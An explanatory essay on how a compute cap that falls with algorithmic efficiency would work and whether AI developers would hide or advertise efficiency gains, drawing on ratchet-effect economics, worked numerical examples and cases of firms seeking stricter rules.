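# Incentives for AI developers to conceal or advertise efficiency gains under compute caps

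## How does a compute cap that falls with efficiency work?

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation a developer may use to train any one AI model. Training is the process of adjusting a model's numerical values using large amounts of data, and developers have made models more capable largely by using more computation for it. Several people who worry about highly capable AI have therefore proposed limiting that computation. A fixed cap would weaken over time because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Some proposals use a ratcheted cap, which falls as training becomes more efficient.

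Under a ratcheted cap, the regulator lowers the compute limit when it learns of a more efficient training method. A developer who finds such a method therefore has a reason to hide it, but also has reasons to tell investors, customers and prospective staff about it. No state appears to have a cap of this kind in force, so predictions of how developers would respond have to rely on theory, their present conduct and how firms have behaved under comparable rules.

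### Training compute and effective compute

Training compute (C) is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

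Algorithmic efficiency (A) is how much capability a method gets from each FLOP, relative to a fixed baseline method whose efficiency counts as 1. Multiplying the two gives effective compute (E), the amount of compute that the baseline method would have needed for the same result:

E = A × C

This is the usual definition in the field, and *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, defines it the same way. The post uses "algorithmic" loosely to cover better training data as well as better algorithms, and its author suspects that data accounts for most of the improvement.

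The main reason to cap C rather than E or capability itself is that nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained it, and by then it may be too late. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that has drafted one of the proposals below, gives this reason in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. A developer can estimate C before the run begins, and outsiders can check it by monitoring the chips. Effective compute (E) has neither advantage. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now, because researchers don't agree on which performance measure to use or when to apply it, and a company could design a model to do badly on the chosen test. A ratcheted cap avoids this difficulty for individual training runs, where the regulator only has to count FLOP. The difficulty returns when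 the regulator decides how far to lower the cap, because that requires a figure for A.

Even the value of C depends on which stages of development are counted. Heim and Koessler would include only pre-training, the long first run, because later fine-tuning usually adds around 1%. A recital in the EU's AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. This choice can determine whether there is an efficiency gain. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. That is a more than thirtyfold saving if only DistilBERT's own training is counted, but no saving if BERT's training compute is included.

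### The rule, worked once

Suppose the cap is 9 × 10^24 FLOP and every developer uses the baseline method. A is 1, so the maximum effective compute that anyone can lawfully put into a model is also 9 × 10^24. One developer then finds a method that gets the same result with a third of the compute. This is an efficiency gain (g) of 3, so A rises to 3. If the regulator leaves the cap unchanged, a run at the cap delivers 27 × 10^24 of effective compute. If the regulator makes a full offset by dividing the cap by 3, the limit falls to 3 × 10^24 FLOP and maximum effective compute returns to 9 × 10^24.

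A regulator could also cancel only part of the gain:

new cap = old cap ÷ g^φ

The pass-through, φ, is the share of the measured gain, g, that the lower cap cancels. The cap offsets the gain fully when φ is 1 and stays fixed when φ is 0. After the adjustment, the highest lawful effective compute is its old value times g^(1−φ). With φ at 0.5, the cap in the example falls to about 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP and effective compute settles at about 15.6 × 10^24, so developers keep some of the benefit and the regulator accepts somewhat more capable models.

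The lower cap applies to every developer, but at first only the one that found the efficiency gain benefits from it. After a full offset, a developer who does not know the new method can put only 3 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute into a model, a third of what it had before. The gain, g, can also vary with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. As Epoch AI reports the results, the transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If a method's gain grows with scale in this way, a regulator who measured it in small experiments would lower the cap too little. A regulator who measured it at the old cap and applied a full offset would lower the cap slightly too much, because the gain is smaller at the new cap.

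### Who has proposed it, and who would decide

In a 2023 *Time* article, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called for a worldwide cap on the computing power used in AI training. The cap would fall over the years to compensate for more efficient algorithms, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He did not say who would lower the cap or by how much.

Under a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, states would prohibit systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. The states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the upper threshold, for the stated reason that dangerous systems will need less compute as algorithms improve. An international agency would take over the adjustments once it existed. Another scheme, which circulated online, is more precise about what triggers a change. Its thresholds would rise slowly on a published schedule and drop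 whenever a new discovery improved compute efficiency. A neutral international board of experts would vote rapidly on each drop, so a discovery the board didn't know about would not lower the thresholds.

Anthony Aguirre's example in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) sets a training cap a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP, and a second cap of 10^20 FLOP per second on running a model. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could lower the limit "if necessary to compensate for better algorithms", or raise it if that seemed safe. As in the online scheme, if a model learned from a larger model's output, its training compute includes the larger model's.

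The most detailed text is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which, like Yudkowsky's article, comes from MIRI. The draft agreement prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would reach the lower threshold in about a week. Training DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about four times the upper threshold. A technical body proposes changes to the thresholds. If delay would be a security risk, its director-general can change them immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless an executive council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto.

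Scher and colleagues do not think a falling threshold is enough. They would also restrict research on AI algorithms, because capability could otherwise keep growing through better algorithms even if compute were capped. In their view, if algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and nobody could acceptably monitor them. Progress might also jump with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold, equal to about two years' progress, and some entirely different approach to AI might need far less compute than present methods. Monitored runs could therefore use only techniques on an approved list, and a new technique in the training code would be evidence of forbidden research. Disclosing such a discovery could thus mean admitting a violation, unlike reporting a lawful one. The technical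 body could also use the monitoring to track how far algorithms had progressed despite the ban and adjust the thresholds accordingly.

None of these texts contains a formula. Yudkowsky and Aguirre both speak of compensating for better algorithms, which reads most naturally as a φ of about 1, but a board or council that votes case by case could choose any value. Heim and Koessler regard the pace of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to fall to track a given level of risk. If society learns to defend itself against models of a given capability, the threshold could fall more slowly or even rise.

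### What the law does now

Existing compute thresholds impose duties on developers but don't stop them from training. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk. According to Heim and Koessler, its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider may also argue that its model poses no such risk. The 2023 US executive order required companies to notify the government of models above 10^26 operations and share their safety-test results. Keep the Future Human notes that the order has since been rescinded.

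The AI Act contains something close to a cap that falls with efficiency. It directs the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary in light of technological developments, including algorithmic improvements. A European developer whose efficiency gains became known could therefore help bring smaller models under the rules. The stakes are lower than under a prohibition, because a newly covered provider would face paperwork, testing and security costs but could keep training.

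Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) builds on their scheme and still presents it as an option that governments might want later and could lose by waiting.

### How fast efficiency improves

According to Barnett, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The low end comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered models from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pre-training. Several estimates are close to that low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites Epoch AI's halving time of eight months, a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of threefold a year from open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year.

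The high end comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It fixes a level of capability, picks out the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any before them, and draws a line through them. Each capability level gives its own slope. The weighted average of the slopes is 60-fold a year, and the median is 16-fold. The result is not firm, because it depends so much on the choice of average. The post's forecast for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's best guess is 10-fold, with an interval from 2 to 50, though the author adds that the figure might change from day to day.

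For a regulator these differences are enormous. The table starts from a cap of 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Gain per year | Cap after one year of full offset | Cap after two years | Effective compute at the cap after one year if nobody lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 10× | 9 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^22 | 9 × 10^25 |
| 60× | 1.5 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^21 | 5.4 × 10^26 |

If efficiency improves threefold a year, revising the cap annually might just about keep up. At 60-fold, sixteen H100 chips could reach the cap after two years of reductions in about two days of computing, so the rule would apply to small university laboratories. If a regulator assumes threefold when the real rate is 60-fold, effective compute at the cap grows twentyfold in a year. The opposite mistake needlessly cuts it by the same factor.

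Past rates may also be a poor guide to progress under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefit grows with scale: the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. If that is right, much of the progress came from scaling up compute, and progress should slow once a cap stops the scaling. Epoch AI finds this plausible but incomplete. The paper's experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, but its conclusions extend to 10^23. Models also improved over the last year without much growth in training compute, which looks more like the effect of better data.

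The estimates are so imprecise mainly because outsiders lack the figures. Developers often do not publish their training compute, and hardly anyone outside the companies knows how much goes into post-training, the later stage that produces today's reasoning models. The tests used to score capability also go out of date quickly. Drawing lines through only a handful of data points can give absurd answers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns of a case where the result would be 5^12 times a year, or fivefold every month. A regulator who relied on public data alone, without the better figures in developers' own records, could hardly tell whether a developer that reported a fourfold gain had achieved a twelvefold one.

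### What a developer can reveal or hide

Someone who has found a more efficient method can choose which facts about it to release. Size disclosure means revealing how large the gain is, for instance that the new method needs a third of the compute. Method disclosure means revealing the technique, so that others can copy it. A regulator needs only the size to apply the cap rule, since g is the only new number in it, while rivals want the method. Publishing the method generally reveals the size too, because anyone with enough chips can run it against the baseline and measure the difference. Publishing only the size does not tell rivals how to achieve the gain.

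The total compute or cost of a training run can also reveal an efficiency gain, though less obviously. Suppose a released model performs as well as one that the baseline method could produce only with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and its developer mentions having used 3 × 10^24. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an A of 3. A cost figure can be converted to compute using the price of computing, though with more error; MIRI puts a run of 10^24 FLOP at around a million dollars. Under a working cap, the regulator would already have the compute figure, since it needs it to enforce the limit, but it would still lack a sound comparison with the baseline.

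The price of running a finished model is separate from the cost of training it, although journalists can easily confuse the two. What a customer pays depends on the model's size, the chips it runs on and the seller's margin. A developer may even use extra compute in training to get a smaller model that is cheap to run, so a model with a low price may have been trained inefficiently. A company can therefore advertise falling prices without saying anything definite about g. Aguirre's scheme is a partial exception because it also caps how fast a model runs, but its training limit would still depend on training efficiency.

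## Why would a falling cap give developers a reason to hide efficiency gains?

A ratcheted cap creates what economists call the ratchet effect, in which people have less reason to perform well, or to show how well they could perform, when good results lead to a harder target later.

The standard example is the Soviet factory, where planners based each year's output target on the previous year's output. According to Susan J. Linz's encyclopedia entry *Ratchet Effect*, managers earned a bonus of 40 to 60% of their monthly salary for meeting the target, and more for exceeding it. But exceeding it also raised the next target, and the planners did not supply more materials to match. A manager who did very well one year was therefore more likely to miss the bonus the next.

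### How much of the reward is left

*The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) treats this as a problem over many periods, in which the manager weighs a higher reward now against higher targets later.

Suppose the manager earns a bonus b for each unit above the target, and each year the planner raises the target by a share λ of the excess. The manager discounts future money at a rate r per year. Now let the manager produce one extra unit this year and change nothing afterwards. The extra unit earns b today. Next year's target is higher by λ, which costs the manager λb. That year's excess is then smaller by λ, so the planner raises the following target by less, and it ends up only λ(1−λ) higher than it would have been. The year after that, the difference is λ(1−λ)², and so on. With discounting, the later losses add up to

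b × [λ/(1+r) + λ(1−λ)/(1+r)² + …] = b × λ/(r + λ)

Subtracting this from b gives the net reward for the extra unit:

b × r/(r + λ)

With λ at 0.5 and r at 0.1, the manager keeps 0.1/0.6 of the bonus, or about 17%. Without discounting, the later losses would add up to exactly b, so the manager gains only from being paid early. If the planner closed half the gap every month instead of every year, the manager would keep less than 2%. The formula gives the same share for a permanent improvement that adds one unit every year. That is the better comparison for a training method, since a developer can keep using it.

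The net reward is small but still positive, so the manager holds back only when the effort and materials for the extra unit cost more than 17% of the bonus.

### When the regulator cannot see what a firm could do

This calculation assumes that the manager knows the planner's rule in advance. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, thought that unrealistic, because planners usually keep the freedom to revise targets. Their model has two periods, and only the firm knows whether it is efficient or inefficient. The planner pays the firm a fixed sum plus a bonus per unit, and sets the fixed sum just high enough for an inefficient firm to keep producing. An efficient firm on the same terms makes a surplus because its costs are lower.

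If the efficient firm produces as much as it profitably can in the first period, the planner sees that it is efficient and sets the second-period payment to leave it no surplus. If it produces only what an inefficient firm would, it loses some profit now but keeps a surplus later. The firm imitates an inefficient one when the loss is smaller than the discounted later surplus, and reveals its efficiency when the loss is large enough. For losses in between, the firm in the model chooses at random, so the planner can never be sure whether a firm with low output is inefficient.

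Freixas and colleagues give an example in which production costs rise with the square of output. If the bonus is the same in both periods, it follows that a firm k times as productive as its inefficient counterpart gives up, by imitating it, a fraction 1 − 1/k of the surplus it hopes to gain later. A firm three times as productive gives up two-thirds. At a discount rate of 10%, imitation is profitable as long as the firm is less than about eleven times as productive. The numbers depend on the cost function, but a firm generally gives up less by leaving a small advantage unused than a large one.

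Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, allow for a whole range of abilities instead of two. Their regulator pays a firm to carry out a project in each of two periods and sees the final cost, but not the firm's ability or effort. They prove that no first-period payment scheme gets every type of firm to reveal its ability. If a firm performs slightly worse than would be best for it in the first period, its loss in that period grows with the square of the shortfall, while its gain in the second period grows in direct proportion to the shortfall. The gain is larger when the shortfall is small enough, so every firm would rather look slightly less able than it is. When the possible abilities lie close together, the regulator's best simple scheme sets the same cost target for all of them.

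The effect disappears from this model if the regulator can bind itself in advance, because it then offers the same terms twice and ignores what it learned in between. Laffont and Tirole doubt that most regulators can do this, since one administration cannot bind the next. Under a ratcheted cap, the regulator would not try to bind itself, because the purpose of the rule is to use what the regulator learns. A developer would therefore know that the regulator would use its disclosure against it.

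### Three years of hidden gains

Suppose again that the cap is 9 × 10^24 FLOP with a full offset, and that one developer's methods improve threefold each year. If it reports every gain, its effective compute keeps returning to 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The table shows what happens if it hides them all, with compute in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Year | Efficiency (A) | Effective compute if the developer hides everything | Cap that a full offset would require | Cut needed if the regulator finds out |
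|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 27 | 3 | 3-fold |
| 2 | 9 | 81 | 1 | 9-fold |
| 3 | 27 | 243 | 0.33 | 27-fold |

By the third year the developer has 27 times as much effective compute as the regulator intended, although it has never trained a model above the legal limit.

The longer a developer hides its gains, the more it also loses by disclosing them. If it discloses after one year, it loses a factor of three in effective compute. If it waits three years, it loses a factor of 27 at once, so its reason to stay silent grows each year. The regulator would find it hard to respond too. A 27-fold cut to the cap would leave a rival that had hidden nothing and still used the baseline method with 0.33 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute, and a lower cap would not undo the models that the developer had already trained.

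The value of hiding a gain depends on the detection lag (L), the time between a developer's first use of the gain and the regulator's learning of it without the developer's help. Suppose a developer has a single gain, and each doubling of effective compute is worth the same to it. If it uses the gain openly and the regulator revises the cap a year later, it benefits for one year. If it hides the gain and the lag is three years, it benefits for three, which are worth about 2.7 years at a discount rate of 10%. A developer in a close race might care far more about this year than about the next two. At a discount rate of 100%, the three years are worth only 1.75, so impatience reduces the advantage of hiding but doesn't remove it. These figures leave out any penalty for being caught.

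How much a developer loses by disclosing a gain also depends on the pass-through, φ. It resembles λ in the factory example, but the planner there keeps raising the target until the whole excess is gone. A regulator with φ at 0.5 lowers the cap only once for each gain and lets the developer keep the rest permanently, so the developer would lose much less by being open under that rule.

A developer does not need to hide all of its efficiency gains. Suppose it reports a twofold gain each year when the true gain is threefold. The regulator halves the cap each time, so after three years the cap is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer's effective compute is then about 30 × 10^24, more than three times the intended level. Its reports would also be believable, because a twofold gain is within the range that outside researchers give for the yearly rate. Laffont and Tirole's result suggests this sort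 of modest understatement is more likely than complete silence.

The example assumes that nobody works out the gain from the quality of the developer's models, and that no rival finds and reports the same method. Both assumptions become less likely to hold as the hidden advantage grows.

### Not looking, not using and not telling

A developer could respond to a falling cap by stopping its search for efficiency gains, by finding them and leaving them unused, or by using them and hiding them. These responses would lead to very different levels of effective compute, which the cap is meant to limit.

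The factory calculation implies that developers would search less for efficiency gains, because research costs money and a full offset would soon remove the extra capability it brings. A developer would still save on computing, but perhaps not much. At MIRI's rough price of a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, a threefold gain would cut the cost of a run at the cap from about nine million dollars to three million. If developers searched less for this reason, the cap would be working better than planned.

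In the models of Freixas and colleagues and of Laffont and Tirole, efficient firms leave a gain unused in the first period so that they can profit from it in the second, which is the last, so no further revision follows. A capped developer would often lack this motive. If it used the method openly under a full offset, its effective compute would at worst return to where it started, after a period of advantage and with a smaller computing bill. It might still hold the method back if the method helped only some of its models while the cap fell for all of them, if it expected the agreement to collapse, or if using an unapproved technique was itself illegal, as it would be in monitored runs under the draft by Scher and colleagues. Linz describes Soviet managers saving materials to meet future targets, and a developer could store up methods in the same way. Its effective compute would stay within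 the intended limit at first, but could jump if it later used several stored methods together.

A developer that uses its efficiency gains while hiding them defeats the cap, but neither of the hidden-information models includes this response. The planner in one sees all of the firm's output, and the regulator in the other sees its true costs, so a firm can look inefficient only by performing badly. Real workers and managers could also hide what they produced. Linz reports that Soviet managers produced extra output without telling the planners, then kept it or sold it unofficially. Laffont and Tirole mention garment workers at Levi's who hid inventories to avoid looking too productive.

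A developer under a compute cap might find it easier to conceal efficiency gains than a factory manager did, because it has no extra goods to hide. The regulator can count every FLOP correctly and still not know how much capability each one produced. The formal models explain why a developer would want to look inefficient, but the prediction that it would use its gains in secret also assumes that it can use a more efficient method without revealing it. If the regulator could always infer efficiency from a finished AI model, the developer would have to perform worse to look inefficient, like the firms in the formal models.

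### Doubts about the argument

Economists who studied Soviet factories did not all agree that managers held back. Keren, Miller and Thornton (1983), in *The Ratchet*, calculated which output would earn a manager the most in bonuses over time under the usual Soviet scheme, and found that the ratchet typically, but not always, led to output below capacity. Bain, Miller and colleagues (1987), in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, found that managers understate their capacity only under certain conditions. They also showed that planners could use the ratchet to get managers to reveal how fast average capacity was growing. Economists also disputed whether Soviet planners raised targets in response to good results, and *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* gives evidence that they did.

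That last dispute matters little here, because a ratcheted cap would write the response into law. The results on capacity are more relevant, but they count mainly against the first two responses. A manager who produces below capacity gives up income today, which sometimes isn't worth it. A developer that uses a gain in secret keeps the full capability, though it forgoes whatever it could have earned by advertising the gain and risks a penalty.

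Another doubt is that the hidden-information models assume the firm knows its own ability from the start, while an AI developer may have little idea how much efficiency remains to be found. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (Bhaskar, 2014) shows that the ratchet effect appears even when a worker and an employer are equally unsure how hard a job is. If the worker secretly shirks, the poor result makes the employer think the job is harder than it is, and the worker gets easier terms later. A developer could gain in the same way by searching half-heartedly for efficiency improvements. The regulator, unaware of the low effort, would see few gains, conclude that progress had slowed, and lower the cap more slowly.

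In Bhaskar's model, the employer can deter shirking only with strong rewards for good results, but these tempt the worker to do too much now and quit if the job comes to look easy. When effort can take any value, no contract gets the worker to put in moderate effort in the first period. This part of the model applies poorly to AI, because a developer can't quit a worldwide cap and keep training large models. Bhaskar also finds an exception to the ratchet effect: if wages cannot fall below a floor, the prospect of later periods can sometimes make the worker try harder.

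The most serious difficulty is that the firms and workers in these models mostly have nobody besides the regulator or employer who would reward them for looking efficient. Laffont and Tirole point this out when they compare their model with one by the economist Bengt Holmström. Holmström's agent tries to prove that it is efficient, because it works in a competitive market that pays for past performance. Laffont and Tirole's firm may try to prove that it is inefficient, because its outside opportunities don't depend on what it did in the first period. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found a similar pattern in the laboratory, where the ratchet effect was substantial without competition in the labour market and almost vanished with it.

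The ratchet effect also seems to depend on what the hidden information is about. An earlier draft of *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* cites a 1992 result by Kanemoto and MacLeod that the effect does not apply when a worker hides ability rather than facts about the job. A plausible reason is that workers can take their ability to another employer but can't take an easy job with them.

AI developers are in both situations at once. Under a worldwide cap, there is no second regulator to offer an efficient developer a higher limit. But investors, customers and researchers can choose between developers, and a reputation for efficiency may help attract them. In the models, each firm also has its own target, whereas AI developers would share a cap. A developer that reveals the size of a gain but keeps the method secret therefore lowers the cap for its rivals too, and hurts them more than itself.

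## When would a developer gain from a tighter cap?

A firm can profit from a rule that hurts it if the rule hurts its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. In *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, Puller (2006) accepts that firms hold back innovation to avoid strict standards, but shows that competition can weaken or reverse this incentive.

### Puller's model

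The model has four stages. First, a regulator announces a pollution standard that will apply equally to every firm. Each firm then decides how much to innovate to make the standard cheaper to meet. After seeing the results, the regulator revises the standard to best balance society's costs and benefits. Finally, the firms compete for customers. Firms can choose not to innovate, but they can't hide their innovations from the regulator.

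Innovation makes the standard cheaper for a firm to meet. It also leads the regulator to tighten the standard, which raises rivals' costs. But the tighter standard raises the firm's own costs too (the ratchet effect), rivals may copy the technology, and research costs money. A firm innovates more than it would under a fixed standard if it gains more from its rivals' higher costs than it loses through the ratchet effect.

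Puller works through an example with two firms that each choose how much to produce. The price is 1 minus their total output, so each firm's profit before research spending is

(1 − 2 × own unit cost + rival's unit cost)² ÷ 9

A firm's profit depends twice as much on its own unit cost as on its rival's, so a tighter standard raises its profit only if it adds more than twice as much to the rival's unit cost as to its own. If the two firms are equally good at complying, the rival's cost increase offsets half the harm from the firm's own.

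In the example, a monopolist does not innovate if the regulator can revise the standard, but chooses an innovation level of 0.12 if the regulator commits to a fixed one. With two equal firms, the level is 0.08 if the regulator can revise the standard and 0.10 if it commits. Competition thus removes most, but not all, of the reason to hold back.

The incentive reverses only when one firm is well ahead. Puller sets a compliance-cost parameter at 0.25 for the leading firm and varies it for the other. When the weaker firm's parameter is between 0.55 and 0.75, the leader innovates more under a regulator who can revise the standard than under one who can't. Over much of that range, the regulator sets a standard so strict that the weaker firm leaves the market. When the weaker firm is only slightly behind, the regulator relaxes the standard to preserve competition, so the leader has almost no reason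 to innovate further. A regulator worried about dangerous AI would presumably care less about protecting a lagging developer.

The leader must also be able to keep its technology to itself. If 40% of each firm's technology reaches the other, innovation in the equal-firm example falls from 0.08 to 0.04, and at 80% it falls to zero. Puller calculated all these results using particular formulas and numbers, and warns that they are sensitive to both. They also apply to a uniform standard, which a compute cap resembles. Under a pollution tax, innovation would lead the regulator to lower the tax, so both incentives would reverse.

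### Two developers under one cap

Suppose two developers face a cap of 9 × 10^24 FLOP with a full offset. The leader has found a threefold efficiency gain, while its rival still uses the baseline method. The table gives compute in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| What the leader does | Cap | Leader's effective compute | Rival's effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the gain | 9 | 27 | 9 |
| Discloses only its size | 3 | 9 | 3 |
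| Discloses the method too | 3 | 9 | 9 |

If the leader discloses the size of its efficiency gain, only its rival ends up with less effective compute than before the discovery. But both end up with two-thirds less than if the leader had hidden the gain. The leader still has three times as much effective compute as its rival, though its model is much less capable than it would have been.

In Puller's model, innovation matters more as the standard gets stricter, so a tighter standard widens the innovator's advantage. But a training method that triples efficiency at every scale gives the same threefold lead under any compute cap. A tighter cap would widen the lead only if the method worked better at small scales. Under a cap of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a fivefold gain would give the leader 15 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute against the rival's 3 × 10^24, while a twofold gain would give it only 6 ×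 10^24. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so a lower cap would have narrowed the lead of a developer that alone had the transformer.

With a constant lead, the leader gains from size disclosure only if the rival falls below what it needs to compete. Suppose nobody will pay for a model with less than 5 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute. After size disclosure, the rival has only 3 × 10^24 and cannot sell a new model, so the leader, with 9 × 10^24, has no competitor. The leader may prefer this to having 27 × 10^24 and competing against a rival with 9 × 10^24, depending on how much customers would pay for the more capable model. Under a full offset, an efficiency gain below 1.8-fold would leave the rival above the minimum, so the leader would lower its own limit and still face competition. With a pass-through of 0.5, the gain would have to exceed 3.24-fold to push the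 rival below the minimum.

Even then, the rival might not be out of the market for long. Unless the agreement also withdrew models trained under the old cap, the rival could keep selling one that was as good as the leader's new model. It would also learn from the size disclosure that a threefold gain was possible. If it found the method itself, it would be back at 9 × 10^24.

The leader could do better by waiting to disclose the size of its gain until it had secretly trained a model with 27 × 10^24 of effective compute. The rival would then need a ninefold gain to match that model under the new cap, up from threefold under the old one. The leader would also need more than another threefold gain to improve on its own model, but its lead would be much safer. A regulator could discourage this by treating the delay as concealment.

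### If the cap followed the average developer

So far, the cap has been based on the most efficient developer. A regulator could instead divide the cap by the average efficiency of all developers. With efficiencies of 3 and 1, the average is 2 and the cap falls to 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. After size disclosure, the leader has 13.5 × 10^24 effective FLOP and the rival has 4.5 × 10^24, just below the minimum of 5 × 10^24. If the regulator used the geometric mean, about 1.7, the rival would have 5.2 × 10^24 and stay in business.

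The difference grows with the number of developers. If there are ten and only the leader has the gain, average efficiency is 1.2 and the cap falls only to 7.5 × 10^24. Disclosing the size of the gain then reduces the leader's effective compute by a sixth, to 22.5 × 10^24, instead of by two-thirds. Disclosure also can't push anyone below the minimum, so the leader has less to gain from a tighter cap as well as less to lose.

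If the cap followed average efficiency, the leader would lose much more by publishing its method. Once all ten developers used the method, average efficiency would be 3 and each would have 9 × 10^24 of effective compute, so the leader would fall from 22.5 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24. When the cap follows the best developer and the leader has already disclosed the size of its gain, publishing the method removes its advantage over the others but leaves its own effective compute at 9 × 10^24. An average rule therefore gives the leader little to lose by disclosing the size of its gain, but discourages it from disclosing the method. The rule also lets the leader exceed the capability that the regulator intended.

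### Who bears the cost of disclosure

Several developers may find the same gain independently. Suppose all ten have found it, none has told the regulator, and the regulator bases the cap on the most efficient developer. Each has 27 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute. If one discloses the gain, all ten fall to 9 × 10^24. The discloser bears a tenth of the industry's loss but keeps the whole benefit of impressing investors, customers and recruits, so it may find disclosure worthwhile even when the industry's loss far exceeds that benefit.

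Hiding an efficiency gain thus benefits every developer, while advertising it rewards only one, so each would like the others to stay silent. A developer that expects someone else to disclose the gain soon loses little by disclosing it first, because the cap will fall anyway. Developers could try to prevent this by agreeing to say nothing. Regulators have accused carmakers of similar collusion over cleaner technology. Puller makes the related point that joint research ventures can help firms suppress innovation if all the research goes through them, but that this is hard to sustain when members can also do their own research.

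The oil company Unocal did this. It belonged to a joint research project on cleaner petrol that the main American carmakers and oil refiners began in 1989, but it also ran its own studies. In June 1991 it showed California's air regulator that refiners could reduce emissions fairly cheaply by changing certain properties of petrol. That November the regulator adopted a standard that overlapped with critical parts of a patent Unocal had applied for but not told the regulator about. Unocal announced in 1995 that it would collect royalties, and courts awarded it 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent.

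A firm can also profit from a stricter rule if it holds a patent on a method that its rivals must pay to use. In the two-developer example, both would have 9 × 10^24 of effective compute and the rival would owe the leader a fee. Such a patent may be hard to enforce in AI, because developers train models in private and outsiders may not be able to tell which methods they used.

### Firms that asked for stricter rules

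Other firms have backed stricter standards that gave them an advantage over their competitors. According to Puller, Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tighter energy rules. Chrysler favoured a higher fuel-economy standard in the 1980s after dropping many of its large cars, while General Motors and Ford generally opposed it. Chrysler's advantage came from dropping those cars, so a firm can want a stricter rule without having invented anything.

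Pesticides provide more systematic evidence. In 2002 Syngenta sued the US Environmental Protection Agency for failing to ban a pesticide whose patent Syngenta had once held. Perlman (2019) argues in *For Safety or Profit?* that this was part of a wider pattern. Once a patent expires, other companies can sell cheap copies, so the original maker may prefer a ban that sends customers to its newer patented product. According to Lab Manager's *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains*, Perlman studied changes in the legal limits on pesticide residues in food from 1996 to 2015 and found that companies' financial interests explained a significant part of the changes, even after she accounted for each pesticide's main safety characteristics. Companies also lobbied for stricter limits on their own less profitable products.

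*Global regulatory agreements and corporations* (Moehlecke, 2021, unpublished draft) looks for the same pattern in international treaties. The 2001 Stockholm Convention bans or severely restricts certain hazardous chemicals, which lets innovative firms sell replacements. The Basel and Rotterdam conventions deal mainly with waste and trade, and offer fewer such opportunities. Countries signed and ratified the Stockholm Convention faster than the other two. Across the three treaties, countries whose chemical industries held more patents relative to national income were more likely to join.

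These comparisons are only suggestive, because treaties and countries differ in many ways besides the interests of chemical firms. Moehlecke's evidence from individual companies is more direct. In reports to the US financial regulator, firms with few patents overwhelmingly described the Stockholm Convention as a risk, while the leading innovators presented it as an opportunity. These reports show which firms expected to benefit, but not whether their support led governments to act.

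In most of these cases, the firms wanted restrictions on products they were ready to replace. The same industry could resist rules that threatened its newer products. *Transnational Corporate Interests and Global Environmental Governance* compares the Stockholm Convention with negotiations over trade in genetically modified organisms. Agricultural companies accepted the phase-out of old chemicals but resisted strict rules on the modified organisms, although many of the same firms were in both businesses. A tighter compute cap would restrict a developer's best future models, so the leading developer has more to lose than a company whose old pesticide faces a ban.

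### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

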